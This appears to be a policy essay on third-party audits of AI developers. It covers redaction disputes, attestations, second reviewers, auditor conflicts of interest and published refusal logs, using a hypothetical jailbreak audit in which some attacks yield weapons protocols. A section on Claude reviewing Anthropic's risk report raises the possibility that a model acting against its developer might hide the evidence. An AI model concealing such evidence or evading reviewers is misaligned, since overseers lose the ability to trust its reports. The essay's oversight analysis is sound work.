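| The auditor states publicly that a redaction matters | Nothing, though it can damage the developer's credibility | Readers can't tell who is right |
| The developer signs a formal attestation | A definite answer on the record, if the contract requires one | It covers only the question asked |
| A second cleared reviewer reads the passage | Nothing, unless both sides agreed to accept the verdict | One more person has read it |
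| A company trust or board steps in | An outside review, or disclosure if it has authority over management | It may share the company's interests |
| A regulator demands the material | Disclosure to the regulator, backed by fines | The public may still not see it |
| A court orders disclosure | Disclosure to the other side in a lawsuit, sometimes in public | It is slow, and the judge can seal the record |

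A public statement about redactions works best when it identifies the conclusions they affect, so that readers know which ones they have to take on trust. For example, "The company removed the main evidence for our third conclusion" is much more useful than "The company made some redactions." In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR tried to mark every place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, which is useful even when nobody disputes the redactions.

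An attestation makes evasion harder, because an executive who signs a statement that nobody deleted transcripts can't later claim to have misunderstood the auditor's question. If the company sells shares, investors could also sue over a false statement. But the wording matters, because "no transcripts were deleted from the archive" could be true even if someone deleted transcripts before they were archived.

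Whoever chooses the second reviewer has a lot of influence over the outcome, because a developer could pick someone who rarely objects and an auditor could pick an ally. The developer and auditor should agree on a short list before the audit begins and draw a name from it at random when they need a reviewer. OpenAI has a protocol for oversight and dispute resolution in its embedded assessments. Such a protocol helps most if someone outside the company makes the final decision.

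Boards can act faster than regulators, but only if they hear about the problem. If an auditor must send complaints through the team it is auditing, those complaints may reach the board late or in a milder form. The prompt, unfiltered contact with boards that evaluators demand would fix this without revealing anything to the public.

Official status alone doesn't give anyone the power to compel an answer. Members of Congress called Anthropic's unwillingness to provide information they had requested "deeply concerning" in a letter to the company published by the office of Rep. Casar, a House Democrat. They asked Anthropic to commit to publishing METR's findings on its cybersecurity incidents in full, and to say when it would do so. Anthropic could ignore the letter if it accepted some political damage, but it could not safely ignore a subpoena.

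### Twelve transcripts too dangerous to publish

Suppose that 12 of the 100 successful attacks in the running example produced a usable weapons protocol, all among the 600 attempts on chemical and biological topics. The developer lets the auditor's chemist read those 12 on its premises. The auditor then writes a paragraph about them, and the developer cuts it as dangerous to publish. The auditor objects that the paragraph is material.

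Both can be right. The protocols would help someone make a weapon, and a description of the attacks that produced them might too, but the count of 12 successful chemical and biological attacks would not. Without that count, readers see only that 1% of all attacks succeeded. They don't learn that 2% of the chemical and biological attacks (12 of 600) produced something usable, which someone deciding whether the risk is low would want to know.

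Anthropic's four tests distinguish fairly well between the protocols and the count. The redaction's scope is 12 transcripts and one paragraph. The public-safety justification is sound for the protocols but weak for the count, so the balance favours redacting the protocols and publishing the count. The redaction is material because the auditor disagrees with the developer's claim that the risk is low.

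The auditor could then offer a substitute: "Twelve of the 100 successful attacks, all on chemical or biological topics, produced instructions that a qualified reader judged usable." The developer might answer that it has patched only nine of the twelve weaknesses and even this sentence would tell attackers where to look. That is a reasonable ground for delay, so the two sides could agree to publish the sentence when the developer has fixed the other three or after 60 days, whichever comes first. Without the 60-day limit, a developer that never fixed them could keep the sentence out indefinitely.

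If they still disagree, they can ask a second reviewer whether the sentence would help an attacker and whether leaving it out would mislead a reader about the risk. Asking the two questions separately prevents the reviewer from treating a dangerous fact as unimportant, or an important one as harmless.

Even if the second reviewer agrees with the auditor, the developer may refuse to publish the sentence. The auditor can then decline to endorse the claim that the risk is low, and explain that the developer removed a sentence both reviewers considered material. This explanation reveals very little that would help an attacker, and the developer loses the endorsement it wanted from the audit.

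The auditor would be in a weaker position if the developer had refused to show it the 12 transcripts at all. The auditor would know from the list of attempts that 12 successes were missing, but not whether they contained weapons protocols or insults. It could only report the refusal and treat the missing transcripts as serious failures until the developer proved otherwise.

### Claude's review of the August report

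According to The Next Web, Anthropic used one of its own models, Claude Mythos 5, as a second reviewer for its August 2026 risk report. The model had access to internal Slack channels, documents and code, and took 24 minutes to check whether the draft misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything the company knew.

Claude began by declaring a conflict of interest, writing that it was "a Claude model reviewing Anthropic's assessment of Claude models". It called the draft candid and largely faithful to the record but made three criticisms. It found one section more reassuring than the full record supported. It pointed out that a mechanism for keeping certain data out of training had failed repeatedly, letting some test material into the training data. It also objected that Anthropic had completely redacted an incident Claude considered among the most informative about the models' alignment.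 Claude thought Anthropic could have published an abstract version.

Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but the incident stayed redacted. Anthropic said the first two criticisms would have been worth addressing in more detail if there had been more time.

An internal model has advantages for this job. It can compare a draft with thousands of internal messages in minutes, and the company doesn't have to show its secrets to anyone new. Outsiders also learned from the review that the redacted incident was important, which they would not have known from the redaction alone.

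The conflict of interest is more serious than an ordinary reviewer's. The report was partly about whether Claude models might act against their developer's intentions, and a model that did so might also hide the evidence. Anthropic chose the reviewer, wrote its instructions, and decided whether to publish the result. A company could run such a review ten times and publish only the mildest version.

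Claude's criticisms therefore deserve more weight than its general approval. Anthropic's staff could check each criticism against the company's records, and they accepted all three. Nobody can check the approval this way, because Claude might have missed a problem or never opened the relevant file.

This kind of review would be more credible if an external auditor wrote the instructions and chose a model from another developer, although that model would have to run where its developer could not read the documents. The company could also announce the number of runs in advance and publish all the results, except for redactions that a human reviewer had checked. Even then, the model could only recommend restoring a passage.

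### Who checks the auditor

Everything so far assumes that the auditor is competent and honest. Developers and the public may both have good reason to doubt this, since an auditor who is too friendly with the developer can do as much harm as one who leaks sensitive data.

Under Anthropic's fairly strict conflict-of-interest rules, an external reviewer may not have a financial interest in the company, and neither may the people who do the review or their superiors. Those people and their superiors also may not be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone at Anthropic. The rules contain nothing about friendship or a shared workplace, the kinds of ties that METR has disclosed. In a field this small, a ban on friendships might leave no qualified reviewers, so requiring disclosure is probably better for such ties.

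The evaluators' letter goes further on business ties. It would exclude organisations that do other significant business with the developer and bar any payment that depends on the findings. Takeover offers can also create a conflict, because an assessor that hoped for one would have a strong reason to stay on good terms with the developer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of its four assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire turned it down.

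Independent funding reduces the pressure but doesn't remove it. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months, but it still depends on the companies for access and free use of their models. Auditors should publish the value of this free use and the names of their donors, because donors can also have preferences about the findings.

Someone also needs to check the auditor's work. A second expert could regrade 30 of the 400 transcripts without seeing the first auditor's verdicts. If the first auditor got 10% of the grades wrong, this check would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one error. An outside security firm, rather than the developer, could inspect the access logs during the same visit to see whether anyone opened files beyond the agreed 400.

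The auditor should also publish a record of its requests and the developer's answers, as Transluce has promised to do at OpenAI. For the audit of 10,000 attacks, the public version might look like this:

| Material | Requested | Supplied | Shown on site only | Refused | Stated grounds for refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of attempts | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |
| Successful attacks | 100 | 88 | 12 | 0 | – |
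| Reported failures | 300 | 291 | 6 | 3 | Trade secrets (2), legal privilege (1) |
| Staff interviews | 8 | 5 | 0 | 3 | Not on the approved list |

The record would show readers how often the developer refused requests and on what grounds. It would also show if an auditor who complained of secrecy had asked for very little. The full version should include dates, because a file is nearly useless if it arrives on the last afternoon of an audit.

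Such a record can't list material the auditor didn't know to request. Employees often point out that material. "They tell you what you're missing," Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale said in a story carried by Boise State Public Radio. The three refused interviews in the table might therefore matter more than the three refused transcripts.

### Whether a list of refusals reveals too much

Developers can object that even a list of refusals reveals secrets. Competitors who saw an entry such as "refused: July biological tests of an unreleased model" would learn that the model existed in July, and an attacker might infer that it had done badly in the tests. A single refusal on grounds of legal privilege could reveal that the company's lawyers were investigating something.

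Broad categories and counts reveal much less. After METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR listed what the published report left out: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report that METR had shared with OpenAI. Sato added that none of the redactions had affected METR's conclusions. Readers learned what kind of material was missing without seeing it.

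Small counts need more care. Every audit could use the same table, including rows with no refusals, so that the presence of a row reveals nothing. The auditor could combine grounds that appear fewer than five times, so the three refusals in the example would become "trade secrets or legal privilege (3)". It could also withhold the table until the developer has released the model.

A count of refusals gives a trivial refusal the same weight as a decisive one, so the auditor should also report how many refusals affected its conclusions. In a few cases, even that might reveal too much. METR found in November that it could not describe some redactions clearly without disclosing what they covered. The second reviewer could read those redacted passages, and the auditor could publish only whether the reviewer agreed with removing them.
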